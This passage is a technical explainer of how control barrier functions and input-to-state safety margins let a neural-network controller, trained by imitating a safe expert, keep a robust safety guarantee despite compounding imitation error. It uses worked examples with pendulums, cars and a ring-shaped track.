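# Robust forward invariance for learned controllers: why an expert's safety guarantee can survive imitation error

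## Safe sets, barrier functions and imitation learning

In control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems such as cars and robots, a set of states is forward invariant if the system never leaves it once inside. When the set contains only harmless states (the car is between its lane markings, the walking robot is upright), forward invariance gives "safe" a precise meaning. The invariance is robust if it holds despite disturbances such as gusts of wind, friction missing from the model, or small errors in the commands.

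Engineers often train a neural network to copy a controller that already works well. The copy is never exact, so its commands are usually slightly wrong, and a safety proof for the original does not automatically extend to it. In *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022) derived conditions under which a form of the safety guarantee does extend to the copy. Their argument uses some older ideas from control theory and one from machine learning.

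### States, inputs and closed loops

The state x of a system is a list of numbers that, together with the future inputs, determines how the system evolves. For a pendulum balanced upright on a motor, the state is its angle and angular velocity. The input u is what the controller chooses, here the motor's torque. A controller, called a policy in machine learning, is a function k that maps the state to an input, u = k(x). Connecting the controller to the system creates a closed loop, in which the state determines the input and the input changes the state. The starting state then determines everything the system does afterward.

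Most of the theory here concerns control-affine systems, which have the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.

The term f(x), the drift, gives the motion of the state when the input is zero. The matrix g(x) gives the effect of each input on the rate of change of each component of the state. Both may depend on x in complicated ways, but the input u enters linearly, so doubling it doubles its effect. In the pendulum that Cosner and colleagues simulate, the drift includes gravity, and the torque adds to the angular acceleration. Their simplified car has no drift, so it stands still until the controller commands a forward speed or a turning rate.

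Substituting u = k(x) into the equation gives the closed loop dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)k(x). The functions f, g and k are usually assumed to be locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any given state their outputs change at a bounded rate as x changes. Exactly one trajectory then starts from each state. Many texts, including the tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), use discrete time steps instead. The ideas below also apply there, with the change from one step to the next replacing the derivative.

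### The safe set and its edge

A single function h can describe the safe set C, which contains every state x with h(x) ≥ 0. The function is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside, so its value indicates how much room is left. For the pendulum, Cosner and colleagues chose an h whose safe set is an ellipse in the plane of angle and angular velocity, sized so that the angle inside it never exceeds 45 degrees.

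It would be natural to take h straight from the constraint one cares about, but this usually fails. Consider a car that drives toward a wall. A driver one metre away at motorway speed has not hit anything yet, and no braking will help. As Schoellig and colleagues point out, meeting a constraint now does not ensure meeting it later, because some states that satisfy it lead to a violation whatever the controller does. *Steering with Contingencies* (2026) draws the practical consequence: since one generally cannot make the whole allowed set forward invariant, one looks for a smaller set inside it. For the car, let d be the distance to the wall, v ≥ 0 the speed toward it and a the strongest available braking. The stopping distance is v²/(2a), and

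h = d − v²/(2a)

is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. The set h ≥ 0 leaves out the hopeless states.

Formally, C is forward invariant under a closed loop if every trajectory that starts in C stays in C for all later time. Checking this directly would mean computing every trajectory. The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo found a way around that in 1942. A trajectory cannot jump, so it can leave the set only by crossing the edge, and it is enough to look at the velocity there. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) puts the condition geometrically: at each boundary point the velocity must point into the set or run tangent to it. In terms of h,

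dh/dt ≥ 0 at every x with h(x) = 0.

The condition is necessary and sufficient, provided that the gradient of h does not vanish on the edge of the safe set. Without this proviso, the condition can hold even though the state leaves the set. For example, suppose h = x³, so that the safe set is x ≥ 0, and x moves left at constant speed, dx/dt = −1. At x = 0, dh/dt = 3x²·dx/dt = 0, which satisfies the inequality, but x then becomes negative. The survey *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) lists the proviso explicitly and adds that other mathematicians rediscovered Nagumo's result several times, notably around 1970.

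### From the edge to the whole set

Nagumo's condition judges a finished closed loop. A designer needs something else, an inequality that tells at each state which inputs are acceptable. The chain rule supplies the raw material:

dh/dt = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u.

Here L_f h is the gradient of h times f, the rate at which the drift alone changes h. L_g h is the gradient of h times g, the change in that rate per unit of each input. L denotes the Lie derivative, the derivative of a function along a flow. For the car, with u the acceleration toward the wall, L_f h = −v and L_g h = −v/a. At constant speed, h falls at the rate v, and full braking, u = −a, exactly cancels this decrease.

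Invariance control requires dh/dt ≥ 0 only on the boundary of the safe set. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, object that the resulting control law is discontinuous and can chatter, switching rapidly back and forth at the boundary. Requiring dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere is too restrictive, because h could then never decrease. A car that started with fifty metres of room would always have to keep at least fifty metres, even if moving closer were harmless.

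Their remedy is the barrier condition

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the set h is large, so the right-hand side is strongly negative and h may fall quickly. Nearer the edge the permitted rate of fall shrinks. On the edge itself α(0) = 0, which leaves dh/dt ≥ 0, Nagumo's condition again. That observation is nearly the whole proof that the barrier condition implies forward invariance.

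With the common choice α(h) = γh, for a positive constant γ, the inequality integrates to h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt), so a positive h may shrink exponentially but cannot reach zero in finite time. A large γ lets the system approach the boundary quickly and brake late, while a small γ forces it to slow down early. In discrete time, *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the same adjustment with a number s between 0 and 1, the largest fraction of h that the system may lose in one step. At s = 1 the rule only forbids leaving the set, and it intervenes earlier as s approaches 0.

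The inequality is also useful outside the safe set if α is negative for negative h, because h must then increase. As Ames and colleagues stress in the survey, a system pushed out of the set by noise or modelling error therefore moves back toward it.

A function h is a control barrier function if at every relevant state at least one admissible input satisfies the barrier condition:

sup over u of [L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x)).

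Whether h is a control barrier function depends on the system and its actuators, not on a particular controller. Given such an h, any Lipschitz controller that always picks an input satisfying the barrier condition makes C forward invariant. Conversely, if C is closed and bounded, its edge meets the gradient proviso, and some controller keeps the system in C, then h is a control barrier function on C. The barrier condition therefore excludes no set of this kind that a controller could have kept safe.

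Choosing h still takes skill. Suppose the designer of the car's controller had used only the distance, h = d. Acceleration changes the speed immediately but changes the distance only through the speed, so L_g h = 0 and the input drops out of the inequality. This leaves −v ≥ −α(d), which does not depend on the braking input. In 2016, Ames and colleagues constructed substitute barrier functions for such cases, but their construction may fail when the inputs are limited. The stopping-distance barrier function avoids this problem because full braking always satisfies its barrier condition.

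The barrier condition can also certify an existing controller. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-dimensional example with dx₁/dt = −x₂ and dx₂/dt = u, the controller u = x₁ − 2x₂ − 1, and h = x₁ − x₂. Substitution gives dh/dt = −h + 1, which is greater than −h, so the controller satisfies the barrier condition with α(h) = h. This check does not require solving the differential equations.

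### Correcting an unsafe action as little as possible

Often an engineer already has a nominal controller k_nom that performs the task but carries no safety guarantee. The usual way to add one is to solve, at each moment, the problem

minimize ½‖u − k_nom(x)‖² over u, subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

At a given moment x is known and u is the only unknown. The objective is a squared distance and the constraint is linear in u, so this is a quadratic program, one of the easiest kinds of optimization problem. If the nominal action satisfies the constraint, the program returns it unchanged. Otherwise it returns the nearest action that does. With a single constraint and no limits on the input, the solution has an explicit formula. If k_nom(x) falls short of the constraint by an amount s, the program adds s/‖L_g h‖² times the transpose of L_g h, which is the direction that raises h most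 per unit of input.

The simplest possible case shows all the parts. Let the state be a position on a line and the input its velocity, dx/dt = u, and let the rule be x ≤ 1. Take h = 1 − x and α(h) = h. There is no drift, so L_f h = 0, and L_g h = −1. The barrier condition reads −u ≥ −(1 − x), or

u ≤ 1 − x.

At x = 0 the system may move right at a speed of up to 1, at x = 0.9 at no more than 0.1, and at x = 1 not at all. At x = 1.2 it must move left at a speed of at least 0.2. The constraint never limits how fast the system moves left. The quadratic program reduces to taking the smaller of k_nom(x) and 1 − x. A nominal controller that always commands 0.5 is therefore left unchanged from x = 0 to x = 0.5. Beyond that point the constraint lowers the speed to 1 − x, so the state approaches 1 without reaching it. With α(h) = 5h the correction would begin only at x = 0.9.

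### Behavior cloning

Imitation learning builds a controller from examples of what an expert does. In general, the expert may be a person with a joystick, a scripted program or a previously trained policy (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). When the goal is to pass on a safety guarantee, the expert is typically a mathematical control law, such as a quadratic program of the kind just described. Unlike with a human driver, an engineer can compute this expert's action at any state without waiting for a demonstration to reach it.

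The plainest form of imitation learning is behavior cloning, which treats the task as ordinary supervised learning. The engineer chooses N states x₁, …, x_N and records for each one the observation c(x_i), where c stands for the sensors, together with the expert's action k(x_i). A neural network k_θ with adjustable parameters θ takes the observation as its input and produces an action. Training searches for the parameters that minimize the average loss

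(1/N) · Σ ℓ(k_θ(c(x_i)), k(x_i)).

The loss ℓ measures how much two actions differ. For continuous actions such as torques, it is commonly the squared distance between them. The search uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the average loss fastest.

Because the loss is an average, it can be low even when the error at some states is large. An average squared error of 0.0001 over 10,000 samples could mean that the network is off by 0.01 at every sampled state, or that it is perfect at 9,999 of them and off by a full unit at the last, which might lie on the edge of the safe set. The average also leaves out every state outside the sample. Errors compound along a trajectory as well, since an early mistake leads to states that the examples hardly cover. The DAgger algorithm addresses this problem by collecting more expert actions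 during training.

### Why copy an expert that already works

Engineers commonly replace a safe expert controller with an approximation for two reasons, both related to what the expert needs in order to run.

The quadratic program needs the exact state to evaluate h, L_f h and L_g h. A simulator can supply that state, since the program that draws the scene also holds the coordinates of everything in it, but a machine at work may have only a camera. Cosner and colleagues give the expert controller the full state, while the learned controller for the car maps a first-person image directly to a forward speed and a turning rate. For the pendulum, the network receives an image and the angular velocity, which a single still picture does not contain. Engineers call such controllers end-to-end because they go from raw sensor data to commands without a separate step that estimates the state.

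The other reason to train a network to imitate the expert is to save computation time. The quadratic program is seldom the bottleneck; Ames and colleagues reported in 2016 that related programs had run 200 to 1,000 times per second on a walking robot and on scale-model cars. Model predictive control takes more computation because it optimizes a whole sequence of future actions at every step, applies the first one and starts again. For nonlinear systems the optimization is nonconvex, so a solver may be slow or stop at a poor solution. A trained network replaces this search with a fixed amount of arithmetic. Schoellig and colleagues group imitation learning with the approximation of predictive controllers for this reason. They name two ways to satisfy the constraints despite the approximation error: building a robust margin into the expert, or projecting the learned action onto the set of safe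 actions while the system runs.

The position on a line shows why some such measure is necessary. At x = 1, the expert that uses all of the permitted speed commands exactly zero. A learned controller that outputs 0.05 there, a small imitation error by the standards of neural networks, moves the state out of the safe set. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, describe the general situation without reference to learning. The engineer means to apply k(x), but the system receives k(x) + d(t), where d is an unwanted disturbance. The barrier condition holds for k(x), and the proof of forward invariance covers only k(x), so it does not show how much of the expert's guarantee remains when the learned controller's action is always slightly wrong.

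## Compounding imitation error, and why drift need not breach the safe set

Compounding error is the growth of the gap between the learned controller's trajectory and the expert's. It can be severe, but a system can move far from the expert's trajectory without leaving the safe set.

### Training error and execution error

Training error measures how much the learned controller's actions differ from the expert's at states along the expert's trajectories. Execution error measures how much the system's trajectories differ when each controller drives it from the same starting state. Behavior cloning minimizes training error, but execution error is what matters once the learned controller is running the machine.

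The same training error can lead to very different outcomes. Suppose the imitation error shifts the state by 0.01 at every step, while the closed loop multiplies any existing gap by a factor a. The gap e(t) then follows

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + 0.01, with e(0) = 0.

After 30 steps, the gap is about 11.8 for a = 1.2 and 0.3 for a = 1. For a = 0.8, it never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.8) = 0.05.

The factor a depends on how the learned controller reacts to states off the expert's path. For example, in the system x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), the expert u = −0.2x shrinks any deviation to 0.8 of its size at each step. If every demonstration starts at x = 0, the expert stays there and every recorded action is zero. A learned controller u = −0.2x + 0.01 has an error of 0.01 on these data and gives a = 0.8. The controller u = 0.2x + 0.01 has the same error on the same data but gives a = 1.2, so no amount of such data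 can distinguish the two.

### The quadratic bound and DAgger

The classical analysis treats actions as discrete choices that are either right or wrong. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the extra cost of imitation can grow with the square of the task's length. Let T be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the learned controller errs at a state the expert visits. Then

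J(learned) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost. The reasoning is short. At each of the T steps the learned controller has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake. After that mistake it may face situations it has never met and pay the full cost for up to T remaining steps. The product is T·ε·T. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001 the bound allows an extra cost of 10, although the expected number of mistakes along the expert's own path is only 0.1. The square is not an artifact of a loose proof, because some problems attain it.

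If the loss is 1 for each step outside the safe set and 0 for each step inside, and the expert is safe, then T²ε limits the expected number of unsafe steps. This limit applies to the average over many runs, so it does not guarantee that any single run stays inside the set.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation), which became the standard remedy. DAgger starts with ordinary behavior cloning. The engineer then lets the learned controller drive, records the states it reaches, and asks the expert what it would have done in each one. The engineer adds these state-action pairs to the data and retrains the controller on everything collected so far. After several rounds, the data cover the states that the learned controller's own mistakes lead to.

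If a controller errs with probability ε at the states it visits, its extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterward. An expert that recovers within a few steps keeps u small, so the cost grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u may be as large as T, and the cost can again grow quadratically. Ross and colleagues also showed that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the trained controllers has a loss on its own states close to the lowest that its class of controllers could achieve on all the collected data. In their 2010 experiments, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

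DAgger suits an expert that is a control law, but it requires running controllers that do not yet perform well. This is harmless in a simulator, but a real machine may leave the safe set while collecting training data.

The quadratic bound is uninformative for continuous actions such as torques and steering angles. A network with real-valued outputs almost never reproduces the expert's action exactly, so ε is 1 and the bound T² exceeds T, the largest possible cost. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, illustrate this with functions of one variable whose slope is at most 1. Such a function can be learned from n exact samples to within an error of about 1/n, but the expected rate of exact mismatches remains 1. They also found that imitation error can grow exponentially with T when actions are continuous.

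### Exponential growth despite a stable system and a stable expert

Simchowitz and colleagues consider a system x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), where the dynamics f are unknown to the learning algorithm. The algorithm receives n demonstrations, each H steps long, from a deterministic expert. It cannot get more demonstrations or run experiments on the system. Execution error is the difference in expected total cost between the learned controller and the expert, where the cost at each step lies between 0 and 1 and changes gradually with state and action.

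The dynamics and the expert are smooth, and the system is stable both under the expert's control and with no controller. Stability here means a strong form of incremental input-to-state stability, in which the effect of any disturbance on later states fades exponentially. One might therefore expect imitation errors to fade too.

They do not have to. The main theorem constructs a family of such problems in which some algorithm achieves a training error of at most a constant times ε_n, a quantity that shrinks as a power of n. Yet for every algorithm that returns a smooth, deterministic controller, at least one problem in the family has an execution error of at least

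C · min{1.05^H · ε_n, 1/(ML²)}.

C is a constant, L limits how steeply the learned controller's action changes with the state, and M limits how sharply that slope changes. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The second term caps the guaranteed growth, and the cap is lower when M is larger. Adding random noise to the actions does not help if the noise has the same distribution at every state. The result covers behavior cloning, offline reinforcement learning and any other method that uses only the expert's data, because the proof relies on the controller's form, not on how it was found. A companion theorem shows that the large errors occur with a probability that does not shrink as n grows.

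The proof pits two systems against each other. Each has a two-dimensional state and two inputs. With the parameter value from the proof, the first system is

x₁(t+1) = 1.25x₁ + 0.375x₂ + u₁
x₂(t+1) = −0.375x₁ + 0.5x₂ + u₂,

and the second is

x₁(t+1) = −0.9375x₁ + 0.375x₂ + u₁
x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂ + u₂.

Each system has its own expert, which brings x₁ to zero in one step and halves x₂ at every step. In demonstrations that start with x₁ = 0, both experts issue the same commands, u₁ = −0.375x₂ and u₂ = 0, and both systems respond identically. The records therefore don't show which system produced them.

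Near the origin, a smooth controller that matches these records must have the form u₁ = kx₁ − 0.375x₂, where the data do not determine the number k. This gives x₁(t+1) = (1.25 + k)x₁ in the first system and x₁(t+1) = (−0.9375 + k)x₁ in the second. The two factors differ by 2.1875 for every k, so at least one has a magnitude of 1.09 or more. Over 30 steps, a factor of that size multiplies a small deviation in x₁ by about 15.

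With no controller, the first system is stable despite the factor 1.25, because a positive x₁ lowers x₂, which in turn lowers x₁. The command −0.375x₂ exactly cancels the effect of x₂ on x₁. The expert can safely cancel it because it also corrects x₁ directly, but this correction never appears in the demonstrations. A controller that always outputs zero would keep both systems stable, but it would not match the demonstrations, so its training error would be large.

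An algorithm could learn a linear expert perfectly from exact data, so the initial deviation in x₁ needs another source. Half of the demonstrations therefore start in a separate region, where the expert has to cancel an unknown nonlinear function to bring the state to the origin. The learned controller only approximates this function, so the state misses the origin by about ε_n in the x₁ direction, and the deviation grows from there.

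The construction depends on the learning algorithm not being given the dynamics f. Simchowitz and colleagues note that an algorithm given f could restrict its search to controllers that stabilize the system, and the errors would not compound, although the search might require a lot of computation. An engineer who has constructed a control barrier function has a model of the system, so the theorem does not rule out a safety guarantee for a controller that imitates a barrier-based expert.

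If the system may be unstable without a controller, the execution error can reach a constant times min{2^H·ε_n, 1}, where the factor 2^H is about a million for 20 steps. No controller avoids this on every problem in the family, even if it is random, discontinuous or history-dependent. The theorem requires a state with enough components, at least 43 for a horizon of 100 steps.

A one-dimensional example shows why the number of components matters. Let x(t+1) = ±1.2x(t) + u(t), where the controller is not given the sign. Any smooth rule behaves like u = kx near zero, so the deviation grows by a factor of at least 1.2 under one of the two signs. Alternating between u = −1.2x and u = 1.2x brings the state to zero within two steps under either sign, and the state grows by a factor of at most 2.4 before then. With many components, there are too many possibilities to try in turn.

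### Demonstrations that cover a neighborhood

The same paper also shows that behavior cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert's demonstrations are spread out, meaning that at each step after the first, the visited states fill a region with a smoothly varying density and seldom lie near its border. The execution error is then at most proportional to H times the training error, plus a term for the states near the border. This holds even if the system is unstable on its own, as long as it is stable under the expert's control and the expert and learned controllers are both smooth.

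Spread-out data determine the number k, which the earlier demonstrations did not. If two smooth functions agree closely on average over a neighborhood, their slopes must also nearly agree, so the learned controller reacts to a deviation almost as the expert would. Demonstrations along a thin line constrain the slope only in the direction of the line. A good expert worsens this problem because it keeps returning the system to the same few paths.

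### The simulation

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on a four-dimensional version of their stable construction. They used 8,192 demonstrations and tested each method from 80 starting states over runs of up to 32 steps. They measured the largest deviation along the direction where the expert stays at zero.

Errors compounded strongly under plain cloning with a squared loss. During training, the network's loss on held-out expert data kept falling while its deviation in execution rose, so choosing the network with the lowest validation loss would have meant choosing a worse controller. Diffusion policies, which are networks that produce an action by refining random noise in several stages, did better. They improved further with action chunking, in which the network predicts a sequence of actions and the system executes several of them before the network receives a new state.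 With sequences of four and eight actions, the error did not grow exponentially. Yet random commands, and no commands at all, did better than every learned controller in the long run. Their errors started larger, but the system's own stability kept them from accumulating.

The authors built this system to be difficult, and 32 steps is a short run. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training does fall into the trap, but not how often real machines contain one.

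### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains when chunking works and what to do when it does not. For example, suppose the system alone shrinks a deviation to 0.7 of its size at each step, but the learned controller wrongly adds half of the deviation it measures. If the controller measures at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.2 per step and reaches 2.07 times its original size after four steps. Now suppose the controller plans four actions at once. Its faulty model of the system predicts that the deviation will halve at each step, so for a deviation of 1 it plans the actions 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. The actual deviation goes from 1 to 1.2, 1.09, 0.89 and 0.68. The controller is as wrong as before, but it measures once instead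 of four times, so its errors don't feed back into its later actions and the system's own stability shrinks the deviation.

A theorem by Zhang and colleagues generalizes this. If the system is stable without feedback, and the controller's plan is stable in its implicit model of the system, then sufficiently long chunks keep the squared trajectory error within a constant multiple of the squared training error, where the constant is independent of the run's length. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the controller's Lipschitz constant and the system's stability constant. The guarantee requires the system to execute the chunk, so it does not cover predicting eight actions and using only the first.

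Their experiments support this. In a simulated task where a robot hangs up a tool, executing somewhat longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while lengthening the prediction alone had much less effect. The network commanded target positions for the robot's hand, and a fast low-level controller tracked them, so the system the network controlled was stable. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without such a tracking controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

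For systems that are unstable without feedback, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the executed actions in about half of the expert's demonstrations, but record the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the system off its usual path, so the recorded actions include the expert's corrections. For smooth systems and controllers, the squared trajectory error is at most proportional to T/σ² times the squared training error on the mixed data, where σ is the size of the noise. Imitation errors enter the system through the inputs, as the noise does, so the noise most strongly excites the directions in which errors would grow fastest. It therefore doesn't have to reach every direction of the state space.

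Without the recipe's noise-free demonstrations, the noisy trajectories drift away from the expert's normal path, and an error that depends on σ remains no matter how much data one collects. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones ruined performance on HalfCheetah. With the full recipe, one round of data collection performed about as well as DAgger and as DART, a 2017 method that repeatedly adjusts the noise to resemble the learned controller's errors.

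The theorem assumes a smooth expert, but an expert that enforces safety with a quadratic program switches formulas where the program's constraint begins to bind. The speed limiter min(0.5, 1 − x) from the line example, for example, has a kink at x = 0.5. Zhang and colleagues expect their results to extend to piecewise smooth controllers but have not proved it. Noise also disturbs the expert itself, so on a real machine the demonstrations must keep some distance from the edge of the safe set.

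### Far from the expert and still safe

These results all concern the distance between two trajectories, or a cost that changes gradually with that distance, whereas forward invariance concerns where one trajectory lies relative to the edge of a set.

Consider a car on a ring-shaped track that occupies the radii from 1 to 2. Its state is the radius r and the angle θ, and the function

h = (r − 1)(2 − r)

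describes the safe set. The expert steers toward the middle of the track, dr/dt = 1.5 − r, and circles at a constant angular speed. The learned controller turns 0.05 radians per second too fast. After 63 seconds it is half a lap ahead, on the opposite side of the ring, and almost as far from the expert as the track allows. By any measure of trajectory error the imitation has failed.

The angle does not appear in h, however, so this error does not affect safety. Suppose the radial command is also wrong by up to 0.05. At r = 2 the expert moves inward at a speed of 0.5, so the learned controller still moves inward at 0.45 or more. At r = 1 it likewise moves outward at 0.45 or more. The learned controller therefore satisfies Nagumo's condition on both edges, and the car stays on the track forever.

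Even exponential compounding in the radius can be harmless. Let y = r − 1.5 be the offset from the middle, so the expert's rule is dy/dt = −y, and suppose the learned controller follows dy/dt = y − 8y³. The two agree at y = 0, so demonstrations along the middle of the track reveal no error. Near the middle, a small deviation under the learned controller grows by a factor of about 2.7 every second. As the deviation gets larger, the cubic term offsets this growth, and the car settles at y = ±0.35, well inside the band. At the edges, y = ±0.5, the learned controller steers inward exactly as fast as the expert does.

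The stable systems of Simchowitz and colleagues behave similarly. If the learned controller's commands are bounded, the system's own stability keeps the state within a bounded distance of its resting point, however fast the errors compound. Whether the state can leave the safe set depends on how large the set is compared with that distance.

Conversely, a learned controller can stay close to the expert and still be unsafe. Suppose the expert drives along the outer edge, with dr/dt = 2 − r, and the learned controller adds a constant error of 0.001. The car then settles at r = 2.001, which is off the track, even though it always stays within 0.001 of the expert's radius. A cost that changes gradually with the state would be almost the same for both, so even a tiny execution error would not reveal the breach. The first expert's guarantee survives a radial error fifty times larger because its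 inward speed at the edge exceeds that error, whereas the second expert's inward speed there is zero.

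## Robust barrier conditions and input-to-state safety

At every state, the learned controller's action equals the expert's action k(x) plus an imitation error e. The system therefore follows

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)(k(x) + e), with ‖e‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest error at any state the system can reach. Control theorists study the same equation for other reasons. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, list delays, rounding, saturation and noise among the causes of a gap between the input a controller commands and the input the system receives. They assume only that the disturbance stays below some bound and is piecewise continuous in time. The errors of a continuous neural network, followed along a trajectory, meet both assumptions, so the theory covers them too.

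The error changes dh/dt by L_g h(x)e, which is at worst −ε‖L_g h(x)‖. Only the component of the error along L_g h affects safety. On the ring-shaped track, the turning-rate error had no such component, so the car stayed safe even as it drifted half a lap from the expert.

*Input-to-State Safe Backstepping* (2026) distinguishes matched disturbances, which enter through the same channel as the input, from unmatched ones, such as a gust that shifts a state the input cannot reach directly. Matched disturbances place no new requirement on the barrier function. An imitation error is an error in the input, so it is always matched.

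### Two safe experts and their tolerance for error

A safe expert may tolerate very little error. Kolathaya and Ames give the example

dx/dt = −x + x²u,

where the rule is x ≤ 2 and h = 2 − x. The controller u = 0 is safe. It gives dh/dt = x, which is greater than −h = x − 2, and the state returns to zero from any starting point.

A constant error of 1 changes the system to dx/dt = x² − x. Starting from x = 2, the state moves outward at an initial speed of 2 and accelerates. Its path is x(t) = 1/(1 − e^t/2), which reaches infinity after about 0.69 units of time. Almubarak, Sadegh and Theodorou (2023), in *Barrier States Theory for Safety-Critical Multi-Objective Control*, re-examined the example and found that the state grows without bound wherever the product of x and the input exceeds 1. At x = 2 the expert therefore tolerates an error of up to 0.5. With a larger constant error, no enlargement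 of the safe set contains the state.

The speed limiter u = 1 − x on the line, by contrast, has no margin for error at its edge, x = 1, but a constant error of 0.05 only moves its resting point to 1.05. Both experts satisfy the barrier condition, so that condition alone does not determine how far an error can push the state out of the safe set.

Kolathaya and Ames repair their example by adding L_g h, here −x², to the input. With the error of 1, the state at x = 2 now moves inward at a speed of 14, and it can't cross this edge unless the error exceeds 4.5. A larger error pushes the state out, but not far, because the correction grows as x⁴ while the effect of the error grows only as x². With a constant error of 5, for instance, the state settles at about x = 2.13.

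Almubarak and colleagues point out that the repair can destabilize the system far from the unsafe region. From any x below −1, the controller u = −x² drives the state toward minus infinity, whereas u = 0 would bring it back to zero. The system still counts as safe because h keeps increasing, but it fails at any useful task.

### Completing the square

The repair works for any control-affine system. Suppose the expert satisfies the strengthened condition

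L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)k(x) ≥ −α(h(x)) + φ‖L_g h(x)‖²

for some constant φ > 0. The last term is the robust margin. An engineer can create it by adding φ times the transpose of L_g h to a controller that already satisfies the ordinary barrier condition, or by writing the stronger inequality into the quadratic program that serves as the expert.

Let y stand for ‖L_g h(x)‖. Under the learned controller, subtracting the worst effect of the error gives

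dh/dt ≥ −α(h) + φy² − εy.

Completing the square in the last two terms gives

φy² − εy = φ(y − ε/(2φ))² − ε²/(4φ).

The squared term is never negative, so whatever the value of y,

dh/dt ≥ −α(h) − ε²/(4φ).

The right-hand side is zero when h equals

h* = α⁻¹(−ε²/(4φ)),

which is negative because α is increasing and α(0) = 0. On the surface h = h*, therefore, dh/dt ≥ 0. By Nagumo's condition, the set of states with h(x) ≥ h* is forward invariant.

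This set is larger than the safe set, so the learned controller may leave the safe set, and the theorem only limits how far. For α(h) = γh, the limit is h* = −ε²/(4γφ), so halving the imitation error ε cuts the possible violation to a quarter.

The argument holds only if the strengthened condition is met in the strip between h = 0 and h = h* as well as inside the safe set. The gradient of h must also be nonzero on the new boundary, h = h*. An expert designed only for safe states may not meet these requirements.

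The speed limiter shows how tight the bound is. With the margin, the expert becomes u = 1 − x − φ, and y = 1 everywhere. A constant error of ε = 0.2 toward the edge leads to these resting points:

| φ | Resting point with the error | Guaranteed limit, 1 + ε²/(4φ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.01 |

At φ = 0.1 the squared term vanishes and the bound is exact. At φ = 1 the system stays far inside the safe set, although the theorem still allows a small violation.

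### Input-to-state safety

A closed loop is input-to-state safe if, for every disturbance of size at most δ, the set where h(x) ≥ −ρ(δ) is forward invariant, where ρ is an increasing function with ρ(0) = 0. Romdlony and Jayawardhana introduced the idea in 2016 for avoiding a set of unsafe states. They modelled it on input-to-state stability, which Eduardo Sontag developed in the late 1980s to describe how far a disturbance can push a stable system from its equilibrium. Kolathaya and Ames restated input-to-state safety for safe sets and took the correction along L_g h from Sontag's designs for stability.

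Kolathaya and Ames defined input-to-state safety to address a practical problem. In earlier experiments with barrier functions, small sensing errors had made vehicles cross the limits of narrow lanes, and delays had made flying robots collide. Engineers usually added a buffer, but they had no method for calculating how large it should be. The function ρ gives this size. *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers* (2025) accordingly interprets input-to-state safety as a bound on the largest safety violation. Kolathaya and Ames limit their definition to disturbances below some maximum, since a very large disturbance would make the enlarged set so big that its invariance would mean little.

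The violation is in units of h, so an engineer has to convert it to physical quantities. In the 2022 tutorial by Alan and colleagues, an unknown torque of up to 0.75 newton-metres disturbs a 2-kilogram pendulum whose safe set is an ellipse in the plane of angle and angular velocity. One choice of margin gives h* = −0.1 and another gives −0.55. Because h is 1 minus a quadratic function, the enlarged ellipses are about 5% and 24% wider than the original in every direction.

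Whether such a violation is acceptable depends on what lies beyond the edge. A 5% violation may be acceptable at a lane boundary with a hard shoulder behind it, but not at a wall. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the method to machines with many joints, where commanded and actual inputs also differ.

### Keeping the original edge

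One way to protect the original set is to apply the argument to a smaller one, as Alan and colleagues noted in 2021. If c = −h* is the possible violation, h − c replaces h in the strengthened condition. Enlarging the smaller set by c then gives exactly the original. For the speed limiter with ε = 0.2 and φ = 0.1, c is 0.1, so the expert's boundary moves to x = 0.9 and it commands u = 0.9 − x − 0.1. The worst error then brings the state no further than x = 1. Designers of predictive controllers tighten constraints on the same principle.

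This approach requires knowing ε in advance. It also requires h − c to be a control barrier function, which does not follow from h being one. The barrier condition lets h fall while it is positive, so at h = c there may be no input that stops it from falling further.

The alternative is a margin that matches the worst effect of the error directly:

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)k(x) ≥ −α(h(x)) + ε‖L_g h(x)‖.

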